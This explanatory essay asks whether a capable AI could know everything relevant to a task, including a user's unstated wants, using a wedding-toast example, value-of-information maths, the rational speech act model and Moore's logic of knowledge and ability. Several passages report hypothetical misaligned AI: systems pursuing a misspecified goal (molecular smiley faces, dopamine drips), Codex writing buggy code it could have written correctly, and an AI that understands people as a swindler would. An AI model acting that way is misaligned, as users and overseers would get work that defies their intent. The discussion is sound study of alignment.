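# Whether a capable AI could know everything relevant to a task, including what its users want

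## What the question means

When people ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system in ordinary language for a picture, a speech or a computer program, they almost never describe the result in full. They leave most of it open, and the system fills the gaps with general knowledge, what it has learned about the user, and guesses. Discussions of advanced AI often assume that a capable enough system would know what a task requires, including details the user never mentioned. Whether that is possible depends partly on the system and partly on the user, since no system can know a preference the user does not have.

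Developers now build on some version of this assumption. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision bases the whole framework on understanding what users, developers and OpenAI itself intend and value. OpenAI also tells its models to use judgment where that understanding is incomplete. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como* (2026) gives an example from the document, in which a model comparing job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. OpenAI therefore expects gaps in its models' understanding, which leaves open whether greater capability would remove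 them.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a two-minute toast for her sister's wedding. The strong form of the claim is that a capable enough assistant knows every relevant fact before it starts writing. The weak form is that it can learn each relevant fact in time to use it, by asking, searching, or showing the user unfinished work. A fact is relevant if the AI's learning it would change which action is best for the task.

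The strong form implies the weak one but is much easier to refute. A single relevant fact that the assistant could not infer from its starting evidence is enough, even if the user would supply it when asked. To refute the weak form, a critic has to find a relevant fact that the assistant could not obtain by any means in time to use it. For example, it would be very useful to know how guests will react to a joke, but finding out just after the user has told it is too late. Whether a fact is worth the effort of obtaining is a separate question.

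Neither form requires the assistant to know everything, because most details of most results do not matter to the person who asked. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a user might have to write a description about as detailed as the pixels themselves to specify an image completely, and that hardly anyone needs such a description.

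### Which facts are relevant

M R and colleagues illustrate the point with a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both answers would supply details missing from the request, but one would improve the picture more than the other. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food.

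Decision analysts call that improvement the value of information: how much better the expected result becomes if someone learns a fact before acting. M R and colleagues write it, for a question *a* put to a user *u*, as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U_u(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U_u(y)\mid h]$$

where *h* is the conversation so far, *o* the answer, *y* a possible result, and *U<sub>u</sub>(y)* the worth of that result to the user. The last term is the expected worth of the best result the assistant could choose now. The term before it is the expected worth of the best result it could choose after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers it might hear.

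Here is how this works for the toast, with invented numbers. Years ago the sister was engaged to someone else, and the assistant has a good story about it. A toast with the story is worth 10 to the user if her sister does not mind and −10 if she does. A toast without it is worth 6 either way. The assistant thinks there is a one in ten chance that the sister minds. If it does not ask, it would include the story, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If it asks first, it includes the story nine times in ten and drops it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Asking is therefore worth 1.6, minus whatever burden answering puts on the user.

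Relevance in this sense differs from uncertainty. The assistant may have no idea whether the guests will sit at round tables or long ones. In the units of information theory, that is a full bit of uncertainty, compared with a little under half a bit for the engagement, yet the answer about the tables would not change a word of the toast. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) criticize assistants that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove, because this method can give a high score to a question with no bearing on the task. They add that when results can be better or worse by degrees, doing well is not the same as discovering exactly what the user intends. An assistant can write an excellent toast even if there is a great deal it doesn't know about her.

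A fact may have no value alone but considerable value in combination with another, as when a guest's name matters only to someone who also knows that he was the former fiancé. The value of information can also be measured in several ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility, which Raiffa and Schlaifer used in 1961, from the most one should pay for the information, which Howard used in 1967. It proves that the two measures always rank sources of information the same way across different decisions only if the person deciding is indifferent to risk. Comparing the value of facts is therefore safer within one task than between tasks.

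### What the user says, means and wants

The formula assumes there is a number for how much each result is worth to the user. But "what the user wants" can mean several things, and an assistant might know one of them without knowing another.

Suppose a user asks an AI for a two-minute toast for her sister's wedding. Her request is underspecified, meaning that several different results would satisfy its wording but she would not accept them all. For example, a two-minute list of her sister's former addresses would fit the wording. What she means includes everything a competent listener would take as understood, such as that the toast should be affectionate and that she will deliver it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes instructions from intentions in this way, and warns that closing the gap between them may require a complete model of human language and interaction,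 including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning.

Her fine-grained intention is what she now wants from the details of the result, beyond what her request says. It may cover sentence length and which relatives to mention, and she may be unable to list these things. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the term "background desiderata" for standards that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals. Its example is a programmer who would not want the assistant to switch to a different coding language. Direct questions will not reveal all such wants, although the missing ones may be easy to guess.

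What she wants now may also differ from what she would want on reflection. She may want a joke at the groom's expense this evening and be glad tomorrow that she left it out. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, which ranks how far an AI's model of its user might extend, describes this as the step from "Do What I Know I Mean" to "Do What I Don't Know I Mean". At the higher level, the AI notices that further knowledge might change the user's mind. Arbital advises that it should normally warn her rather than act on what it thinks she would have said. Similarly, the revised Model Spec, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, states that the model may help a user reflect but should not treat its forecast of her eventual decision as a decision she has made.

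Researchers do not consistently distinguish between the different things that "what users want" can mean. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that work on alignment rarely deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and that desires and intentions also appear as possible targets. An AI could therefore "know what we want" in the sense of understanding what a request implies, without knowing the user's considered view.

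### Five kinds of unknown

A hidden want is one that the user already has but the AI has not been told about. For example, the user wants the toast to leave out the old engagement because her sister hates any mention of it. At least two people know this fact. If the assistant cannot infer it, that counts against the strong claim, but the weak claim still holds as long as the assistant can ask.

The evidence may also fit several incompatible accounts of what a person wants, which philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose the user has cut the jokes from every speech she has shown the assistant. She may dislike jokes in speeches, or she may be afraid of telling them badly, in which case she might welcome one that is hard to get wrong. Another kind of evidence may or may not show which explanation is right.

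She will know whether she wants *this* toast to be funny only when she reads a draft. This is an unformed want, one the user does not have yet but will form later. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay in "a unique tone" and cannot answer when the assistant asks what sort. She finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant. She realises only after several more exchanges that she wants a narrative that reveals something personal but is emotionally restrained.

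What an assistant could know in advance depends on whether its draft reveals a want the user already had or helps to create one. Kim and colleagues assume in their model that users already lean towards what they later discover, but acknowledge that real users may form their intentions entirely during the exchange. If the leaning is there, a good enough predictor could in principle know how the user will react before she does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction generally helps to create wants. If the draft does this, the assistant would partly be predicting its own influence.

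The toast also needs a last line. The user has two candidates, likes both, and would not come to prefer either however long she thought about it. Her want is indeterminate, meaning that no fact, now or later, makes one of them the line she wants. An assistant that cannot say which line she wants is therefore not missing any knowledge, and it can pick either without letting her down. This case is hard to tell from the previous one, because a user who has no preference will give the same answer when asked as a user who has not formed one yet.

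Finally, suppose the user dislikes being predictable. The assistant has written two drafts and tells her which one she will choose, and she then chooses the other. The assistant may know that she would take the first draft if it said nothing, and that she will take whichever draft it does not name. But it cannot tell her which draft she will choose and be right. The value-of-information formula does not cover this case as it stands, because it treats each draft's value to the user as fixed while the assistant talks to her. The formula has similar trouble with the unformed want, where there may be no settled value to estimate.

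### Knowledge as capability, not motive

If the assistant mentions the engagement in the toast, it may not have known that the subject was unwelcome, or it may have known and mentioned it anyway. An AI may know what its user wants and not care, so its knowledge alone does not determine how it will behave.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, built this distinction into a definition in 2018. He proposed that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because he reads its aim *de dicto* (under the description the assistant itself would give), and that aim is to get what the operator wants. Read *de re* (in terms of the actual thing the operator wants), the aim is wrong,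 because the assistant is trying to get apples and the operator wants oranges. An assistant that knew everything about its operator would be a better assistant because it would make fewer mistakes, but it would be no more aligned.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that the definition leaves out urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, and makes them look less important by treating them as mere matters of competence. Christiano conceded that a definition should not be used to rank research problems, but maintained that the problems his definition covers are still worth discussing separately from problems of competence. The separation is useful for the present question because it classes ignorance of what a user wants as a limit on what an AI can do.

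The 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turned the distinction into something closer to a test. It counts a model as misaligned if the model produces output B where the user would prefer output A, and could both have produced A and told the situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. The paper offers this as a sufficient condition, so a model that does not meet it may still be misaligned in some other way. But the condition does not cover a model's failure to satisfy a want it could not have detected. An assistant that put the story in the toast would meet the condition if it could have worked out the sister's feelings from her messages and could have written a toast without the story, but not if it had no means of learning about her feelings.

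The Codex researchers applied the test by placing three worked examples before each of 158 programming exercises. Codex wrote worse code when those examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap grew with the size of the model, and an instruction to write correct code despite the bugs narrowed it only a little. The better results after correct examples showed that Codex could do the job. The researchers did not measure whether it could tell what the user wanted, but assumed that a little further training would teach it to detect the instruction.

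Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, repeated the definition in a post that encouraged others to measure misalignment in existing models. A commenter objected that a user who prefers working code to buggy code does so only if all else is equal. The user may also want the code to be short, clear, elegant, amusing and free of profanity. The commenter argued that a failure on one of these counts shows misalignment only if the model could have done better on all of them taken together and understood well enough how the user would trade one against another. Barnes agreed that the definition contains an implicit "all else being equal", though she did not expect this to change many conclusions about the models of the time. She replied that A would ideally be the best answer according to the user and B every worse answer, but that narrower categories are simpler to analyse.

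Her ideal version makes the test require much more knowledge. A model would need to know how its user weighs many qualities at once, which is most of what a fine-grained intention consists of. The test also assumes that the user has a ranking of the possible answers. She has one for how to handle the old engagement, but she may have none for the tone of the toast until she has read a draft.

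## The argument that a capable AI would know what users want

People who expect a capable enough AI to know a user's ranking of the possible results, assuming the user has one, usually argue from general intelligence, from physics, or from the usefulness of understanding people. These arguments often appear together, but they support different conclusions about how much the AI would know.

### General intelligence

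Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected to stories in which a powerful AI does something absurd with a benevolent instruction. In one of them, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told in the *New Yorker* in 2012, a computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore thought that no machine could be both that powerful and that confused. His argument runs roughly as follows:

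1. An AI can become powerful only by understanding a great many subtle things about the world.
2. Seeing that "maximize human pleasure" does not mean a dopamine drip is no harder than understanding many of those things.
3. An AI too confused to see it would be just as confused about much else, and would never have become powerful.
4. A powerful AI therefore understands what the instruction means.

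*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) found the same inconsistency in an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that takes its goal from a neural network trained to recognize smiling human faces. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because the network classifies them as smiles. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that such an AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

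Yudkowsky answered that the network sets the goal, and nothing inside the AI rereads the code to work out what the programmers meant. On this view, the AI counts both kinds of face even though it may be able to tell them apart. His example therefore doesn't count against Loosemore's argument about what the AI would know.

Loosemore also pointed out that a capable AI would know its own reasoning is fallible, because some of its concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it sometimes has to cut a search short. If its programmers protested that a dopamine drip was not what they meant, it should take the protest as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to notice a misunderstanding once someone objects. It is a weaker reason to expect the AI to know what its programmers meant before they objected, since here they supply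 the missing fact.

The weakest step is the third, which treats competence in one area as a guide to competence in another. Many excellent programmers are poor judges of what other people want, and the same could in principle be true of an AI. In practice, AI systems that learn from human writing have learned a good deal of common sense about requests. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) give an example of the common sense involved in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*. A friend who goes to get you coffee will not return with a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, although you never ruled these out. They add that no major benchmark measures whether an AI does what its user means, so it is hard to say how far AI systems' common sense extends.

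Even if every step holds, the argument covers only mistakes that show confusion. An assistant that thought a wedding toast should list the sister's former addresses would be confused, and one might well doubt its other abilities. But an assistant that doesn't know the sister hates any mention of her old engagement has made no error of reasoning. Its ignorance isn't evidence that it is weak in other ways, so one can't infer from its other abilities that it knows.

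### Physics

The argument from physics applies to one person's details as much as to human values in general:

1. Physical facts about a person, chiefly facts about her brain, fix what she wants.
2. It is possible to measure those facts.
3. A strong enough system could compute her wants from the measurements.
4. A strong enough system could therefore know everything she wants.

Philosophers dispute the first premise, but Yudkowsky (2007) makes a similar claim in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He writes that a finite message could describe every judgment a person would make. He measures the message's length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. If he is right, there is a limited amount to learn about anyone. But he adds that a finite message can still be long, and a request for a two-minute toast contains very little of it.

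The second premise is, at most, true of some future technology. A writing assistant has the user's request and perhaps her old messages, but no scan of her brain. Even with a scan, small measurement errors may grow until the forecast is useless, and the computation may take too long. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that even a very capable AI would know what its user wants from ordinary evidence.

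The third premise has a further difficulty. An Arbital passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to Arbital, superintelligent systems would probably be good at collecting the data, and the function could be much simpler than a full list of human values. But as of 2017, no formal proposal for such a function had survived criticism.

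Without some such rule, perfect prediction might not be enough. An AI might predict the user's every movement from the positions of her molecules without ever treating some of those molecules as a person who means and wants things. It would then be unable to say what she wants. One reply is that an AI could learn the ordinary concept of wanting from human writing and apply it to its own predictions. If it foresaw that she would read a draft, wince and delete the story, it could draw the same conclusion as anyone watching her. That conclusion would often be good enough for a toast, but it would be as uncertain as any other judgement of what someone wants from how they behave.

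### Usefulness

The success of an AI that works among people depends partly on what they do. They may buy what it offers, grant it permission, help it or get in its way, depending largely on what they want. An AI that understands their wants better will predict their actions better and so get more of whatever it is after. A capable agent tends to acquire knowledge when the benefit to it outweighs the effort of acquiring it, so a capable AI should come to know what people want, whether its own goals are kind, selfish or bizarre.

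An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't assume the AI means well, since a swindler needs to understand his victims about as well as a friend does. It also explains how the AI's knowledge would improve, because an AI with false beliefs about people will keep making predictions that fail. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Barnett also quotes, recalled that people in the field used to assume an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what it needed to know about their values.

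The words "what it needed" limit the argument. The date and the budget matter to an AI selling flowers for the wedding, but knowing about the old engagement would not change which bouquet it should offer, so the value of that information is zero. For the assistant writing the toast in the earlier example, asking about the engagement was worth 1.6. Usefulness therefore supports detailed knowledge of a user only where the AI's success depends on the details and the benefit of knowing them outweighs the burden of learning them.

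An AI can also make useful predictions about what a user will do without knowing why. If the user has cut the jokes from every speech so far, the AI can predict that she will cut the next joke too. It would need to know her reason only to decide whether to offer her a joke anyway.

### How a listener recovers more than the speaker said

None of these arguments explains how a system could infer what a few words leave unsaid. Psychologists have a mathematical account of how people do it, called the rational speech act model, which Goodman and Frank (2016) describe in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. The model builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers choose their words to be helpful. A listener who assumes this can ask why the speaker chose these words and not others.

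In their example, a speaker and a listener look at three faces. One has glasses only, one has glasses and a hat, and one has neither. One of the three is the speaker's friend, and the speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". She says "glasses". The model has three parts:

$$P_{\text{Lit}}(w\mid u)\propto T_u(w)\,P(w)$$

$$P_S(u\mid w)\propto P_{\text{Lit}}(w\mid u)^{\alpha}$$

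$$P_L(w\mid u)\propto P_S(u\mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here *w* is the face that belongs to the friend and *u* is what the speaker says. *T<sub>u</sub>(w)* is 1 if the words are true of that face and 0 if they are not, and *P(w)* is how likely the listener thought that face was before hearing the words. α measures how strongly the speaker favours more informative words. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities add up to 1 after scaling.

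The first line describes a literal listener, who considers only whether the words are true. The second describes a speaker who prefers words that would lead this literal listener to the right face. The third describes a listener who reasons about that speaker. Suppose all three faces are equally likely at the start and α is 1.

If the literal listener hears "glasses", he rules out the bare face and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. If he hears "hat", he is certain that the face is the one with both. If the speaker's friend has only glasses, "glasses" is the only true word she can say, so she says it with probability 1. If her friend has both, "glasses" would give the literal listener a 1/2 chance of finding the right face, and "hat" would make him certain. She chooses between the words in proportion to these probabilities, 1/2 and 1, so she says "glasses" one time in three and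 "hat" two times in three.

The reasoning listener hears "glasses" and compares 1 with 1/3. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 3/4 and 1/4.

| | Glasses only | Glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, on hearing "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the speaker would say "glasses" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Reasoning listener, on hearing "glasses" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The listener infers, though not with certainty, that the speaker's friend has no hat, because the speaker would probably have mentioned one. People reason in much the same way. Goodman and Frank report that participants who know the speaker's two options tend to choose the face with glasses only. In a related experiment with geometric shapes, participants divided $100 among the objects a speaker might mean. The model closely matched their average bets once the researchers had measured which objects people expected speakers to mention.

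But one chance in four remains that the friend has a hat. A more careful speaker, with a higher α, would reduce it. In this game the probability of the glasses-only face is (1 + 2<sup>α</sup>)/(2 + 2<sup>α</sup>), which is 5/6 when α is 2 and 17/18 when α is 4, and stays below 1 for every finite α. A listener who is better at applying the formula can't remove the remaining doubt, because it comes from what the speaker might have done.

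The result also depends on which other words she could have used. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through a similar game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. On hearing "blue", the reasoning listener gives the blue square a probability of only 0.6. Hearing "blue" makes the circle less likely, because "circle" would have identified it exactly, but no single word would have identified the blue square.

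The listener's prior beliefs also matter. Suppose both listeners think the speaker is three times as likely to mean the friend with the hat as the friend without one. On hearing "glasses", a literal listener gives the glasses-only face a probability of 1/4, and the reasoning listener gives it 7/16. Reasoning about the speaker still raises the probability of that face, but it no longer makes that face the better guess. Two equally capable listeners can therefore hear the same words and reach different conclusions because they know different things about the speaker's friends.

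Evidence about the speaker can also change how listeners interpret her words. The lecture slides *Rational speech acts* (2020) present an experiment by Yurovsky, Case and Frank in which adults and young children heard a speaker say she had had "carrots and bees" for dinner. Some had first heard her say sensible things, such as that her cat had three little kittens, while others had heard her say odd things, such as that it had three little hammers. Those who had heard the sensible things were more likely to decide that she meant "peas".

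An AI can infer much of what the user wants from the toast by similar reasoning. If she had wanted to humiliate her sister, she would have said so, since nobody expects that of a wedding toast. Her silence is therefore good evidence that she wants something kind. It is much weaker evidence that the engagement story is welcome, since she may never have considered that an assistant might tell it and so never decided whether to warn against it. Yudkowsky similarly observes that wishes sound safer than they are because people do not even consider the plans they would find appalling. Goodman and Frank also distinguish the rational speaker whom listeners imagine from real speakers, who are often hurried, self-centred or mistaken.

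### Knowing what people mean without acting on it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to Loosemore in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He granted that a superintelligence should understand what its user means, perhaps better than she does, but denied that it must therefore act on that understanding, because an AI's goals come from what programmers put into it while it was still weak. In the passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger argues that the programmers' imperfect understanding continues to drive the AI's actions long after the AI can see their mistake. Soares similarly warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as its makers programmed it, which may not be what they intended.

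Bensinger also doubted that understanding meaning is a single skill. He thought it might consist of thousands of separate problems, with different kinds of meaning needing different methods. If so, Loosemore had less reason to infer that a generally powerful AI would understand any particular instruction, although Bensinger did not doubt that a superintelligence eventually would.

Yudkowsky's essay on wishes later became central to a dispute over what he and others had believed about AI. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you have a device that brings about any outcome you specify. It does not understand English, so you tell it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Many readers took the story as a warning that AI would struggle to understand what people want. In May 2024, Yudkowsky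 added a note calling this a misrepresentation. He wrote that his point was how much information human values contain, and therefore how much a designer has to get into an AI's goals, not that a superintelligence would be unable to predict those values.

Barnett, who started much of the argument in 2023, agreed that MIRI's writers had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. But he claimed they had also expected trouble with a separate task, producing an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. Understanding values is not enough to provide such a function, because an AI that understands them might still lie or stay silent. Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, came close to providing one. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's, and it generally did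 what users intended. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he thought MIRI should now expect alignment to be somewhat easier.

His reading has decent textual support. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room while filling a cauldron, and called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. He explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

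MIRI's side also has a strong reply. It always said the main difficulty was getting an AI to adopt the right goal, and a model that describes good outcomes well may have other goals. One critic remarked that people could already find out what is good by phoning a stranger, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while developers might build a language model's judgments directly into a more powerful system. Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their position much. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would give people something only if it cared about them in precisely the right way, and that this is hard to achieve.

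Both sides expect a capable enough AI to understand human values, which matters more here than where they differ. Barnett's evidence suggests that AI systems develop a good part of that understanding well before superintelligence.

### From human values to one user's details

Barnett's standard was the judgment of an ordinary person. Such a person, having never met the family, would know that a wedding toast should be affectionate and that former fiancés are a delicate subject, but not whether this sister minds the story. General knowledge might justify the one-in-ten estimate in the earlier example, but only evidence about the sister could justify near certainty.

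The gap grows with the number of details. Suppose a toast involves twenty choices on which users differ, and general knowledge lets the assistant guess each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get eighteen right on average, which may be enough for a very good toast, but it will get all twenty right only about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12).

An AI that knows more about people in general does not necessarily know more about what a particular person wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that preferences vary with the task and with the user's expertise, values and situation. An explanation that suits one reader may seem condescending to another, and the same person may want a different answer when browsing than when making an important decision. If two groups want different things,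 a system that learns to please people on average may settle on a compromise that neither group wants.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It found that tailoring answers to a user's values depended less on how much the model knew about the user than on picking out the values relevant to each query. Knowing which considerations matter in a given situation is largely a matter of general knowledge, so general knowledge may help with tailoring more than one would expect. However, the system took the weight of each value from the user's profile. It also used the same method to pick relevant values for everyone, although the paper acknowledges that one situation may raise different values for different people. The test scenarios were synthetic, so the relative importance of general knowledge and knowledge of the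 user may differ with real users.

General understanding therefore supports the weak claim more than the strong one. An assistant can use it to recognize that a former engagement is worth asking about, but can learn the answer only from the user, her sister or some record of what they have said and done.

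## How a missing fact limits what an AI can do

An assistant that can't find out whether the sister minds the engagement story still has to write a toast. It can guess based on the odds, and a better assistant will estimate them more accurately. But the evidence limits how often any assistant can guess correctly, however well it reasons.

### The capability ceiling

Suppose the user has already decided how her toast should open but has not told the assistant. She wants one of these: a story from her sister's childhood, the story of how the couple met, a poem, or a joke. Let *X* be the opening she wants and *C* be all the information the assistant has, including her request, any earlier messages, and what it learned in training.

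However the assistant works, it ends up turning the evidence into a choice, *g*(*C*). When the evidence is *c*, the choice is right with whatever probability *c* gives to that opening, and this can't exceed the probability of the likeliest one. Averaging over all the evidence the assistant might have gives

$$P(\text{success})=\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[P(X=g(C)\mid C)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\max_{x}P(X=x\mid C)\Big]$$

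The right-hand side is the capability ceiling, the best success rate any system could reach with the information it has. An assistant reaches it by always choosing the most likely opening.

Suppose the probabilities that a user wants each of the four openings are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a thousand users have all given the assistant exactly the same evidence. If it opens every toast with the childhood story, the most likely choice, it satisfies about 400 of them, and no other policy would do better on average. Varying the choice lowers the success rate. An assistant that picked each opening as often as users want it would succeed only 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30).

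Asking a question can raise the ceiling a good deal, leaving aside the trouble of answering it. The assistant might ask the user whether the toast should open with the childhood story. If she says yes, as she would in 40% of cases, it is certain to be right. If she says no, it chooses the story of how the couple met, which is what she wants in another 30% of all cases. The assistant is then right 70% of the time. Letting her choose between two finished versions has the same effect.

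| What the assistant does | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| Sends one version without asking | 0.4 |
| Asks whether she wants a joke | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Asks whether she wants the childhood story | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Offers the two likeliest versions | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Asks two well-chosen yes/no questions | 1.0 |

Two yes/no questions are enough because they have four possible pairs of answers, one for each opening. In general, a question with *m* possible answers raises the ceiling to at most the sum of the *m* largest probabilities, so each yes/no question can at best double it. If the right opening is worth 1 to her and any other is worth 0, the table also gives the value of information from asking about the childhood story, which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

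The formula contains an expected value because some users leave more evidence than others. Suppose half the users mentioned the opening in an old message that the assistant can read, and the rest left no clue. The ceiling for the whole group is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Greater capability can therefore help in two ways. An assistant that wrongly thought the poem was most likely would succeed 20% of the time, and better judgment would raise that to 40%. To exceed 40%, it needs more evidence, which a more capable assistant may be better at getting, perhaps by thinking to look through her drafts of an earlier speech. Adding that evidence to *C* raises the ceiling.

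Nobody has a thousand users with identical evidence, so people can rarely calculate the ceiling for a real task. If every system fails at a task, they may have reached its ceiling, or they may all have overlooked a clue.

An AI's best possible chance of success falls when many details must all be right, as with the toast described earlier, which involved twenty choices. If the AI guesses each of ten independent details with 90% accuracy, its chance of getting all ten right is 35%. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 99% accuracy on each detail.

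How often the assistant gets everything right depends on whether its guesses are independent. A user who wants a formal greeting probably wants a formal ending too, so the assistant will tend to get both right or both wrong. If all ten guesses were always right or wrong together, the assistant would get everything right 90% of the time. If no piece of work ever contained more than one mistake, every piece would contain exactly one, and the assistant would never get everything right.

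### When the ceiling disappears

The figure of 35% applies only if one wrong detail spoils the whole. If the user gives credit for each detail separately, the same assistant scores nine out of ten on average. Most writing is closer to the second case.

The ceiling also rises if she would accept more than one version. Let *A* be the set of versions she would accept. The ceiling becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\max_{y}P(y\in A\mid C)\Big]$$

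where *y* is the version the assistant sends. Suppose everyone who wants the childhood story would be just as happy with the story of how the couple met. By sending the second story, the assistant now succeeds 70% of the time without asking anything, although that story is the first choice of only 30%. If everyone would be happy with it, the assistant succeeds every time and still has no idea which opening any of them had in mind.

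Finally, the user may be able to send the work back. If she says only "not that one", an assistant that tries the openings in order of likelihood will find the right one within two attempts in 70% of cases, within three in 90%, and within four in all of them. Software developers often work like this. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the maintainers of software projects review code written by AI models, it cautioned that the comparison with human developers was unequal, because the models had one attempt while humans usually revise their work after feedback.

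A missing fact therefore firmly limits what an AI can do only if someone insists on a particular detail, the evidence doesn't settle what it is, and the AI can't correct a mistake. The toast meets these conditions if the assistant sends it straight to the sister, but not if the user reads a draft first.

### Whether ignorance is a lack of capability

One could say that an assistant stuck at 40% is not capable enough, or that it is capable but uninformed. Moore (1985) discussed the same problem in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, using the example of a man who wants to open a locked safe. The man is physically able to turn the dial, and some sequence of turns would open the door. AI planning programs of the time usually relied on the assumption that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform an action that would achieve it. By that standard the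 man can open the safe, but Moore thought it highly misleading to say so when the man doesn't have the combination.

Moore's explanation was that the man does not know what action to take. He may know that dialling the combination would open the safe, but he doesn't know whether dialling the combination means dialling 12-40-7 or 12-40-8. In slightly simplified notation, Moore's basic condition for an agent *a* to be able to achieve *P* by doing *ACT* is

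$$\exists x\;K_a\big[(x=ACT)\wedge \mathrm{Res}(x,P)\big]$$

Here *K<sub>a</sub>* means "*a* knows that", Res(*x*, *P*) means that doing *x* would result in *P*, and *x* is an action described in a way that *a* could simply carry out, such as "dial 12-40-7". Because ∃*x*, "there is an action", comes before *K<sub>a</sub>*, there has to be one particular action that the agent knows would work.

Logics of strategic ability, which describe what agents can bring about through their choices, draw the same distinction. They separate three statements that ordinary English tends to run together:

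| Statement | In symbols | True of the man at the safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Some action would open it | ∃*x* Opens(*x*) | Yes |
| He knows that some action would open it | *K* ∃*x* Opens(*x*) | Yes |
| There is an action he knows would open it | ∃*x* *K* Opens(*x*) | Only if he has the combination |

The assistant writing the toast is in the same position. It knows that one of the four openings would please the user, but it doesn't know which one.

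For simplicity, Moore also assumed that agents draw every logically valid inference from what they know. No person does this, but the assumption makes the example more relevant to very capable AI. The man at the safe is already a perfect logician and still can't open it, so more reasoning power of this kind would not help him.

Moore observed that a man who does not know the combination to a safe can still open it if he has a piece of paper with the combination on it, because he can read it and then dial. The full definition therefore also counts an agent as able if he knows a first step after which he will be able to finish. The weak claim about AI requires only this, since the AI's first step can be to ask the user.

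However, a first step is informative only if the one taking it can interpret the result. In Moore's example of a litmus test, someone who sees a strip of red paper learns nothing about the acidity of a solution unless he knows that the paper has been in the solution and how its colour depends on the acid. Similarly, if the assistant asks about the opening and the user replies "keep it light", the reply helps only if the assistant knows how people who want a joke tend to answer differently from people who want a childhood story. Finding out what a user wants therefore takes some skill, even when she is willing to answer.

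One could fairly object that failing to open the safe does reflect on the man's abilities, because an expert safecracker would not need the combination. He could feel for the movement of the lock, drill through the door, or try every setting. Three numbers from 0 to 99 give a million settings, which would take about 116 days to try at ten seconds each.

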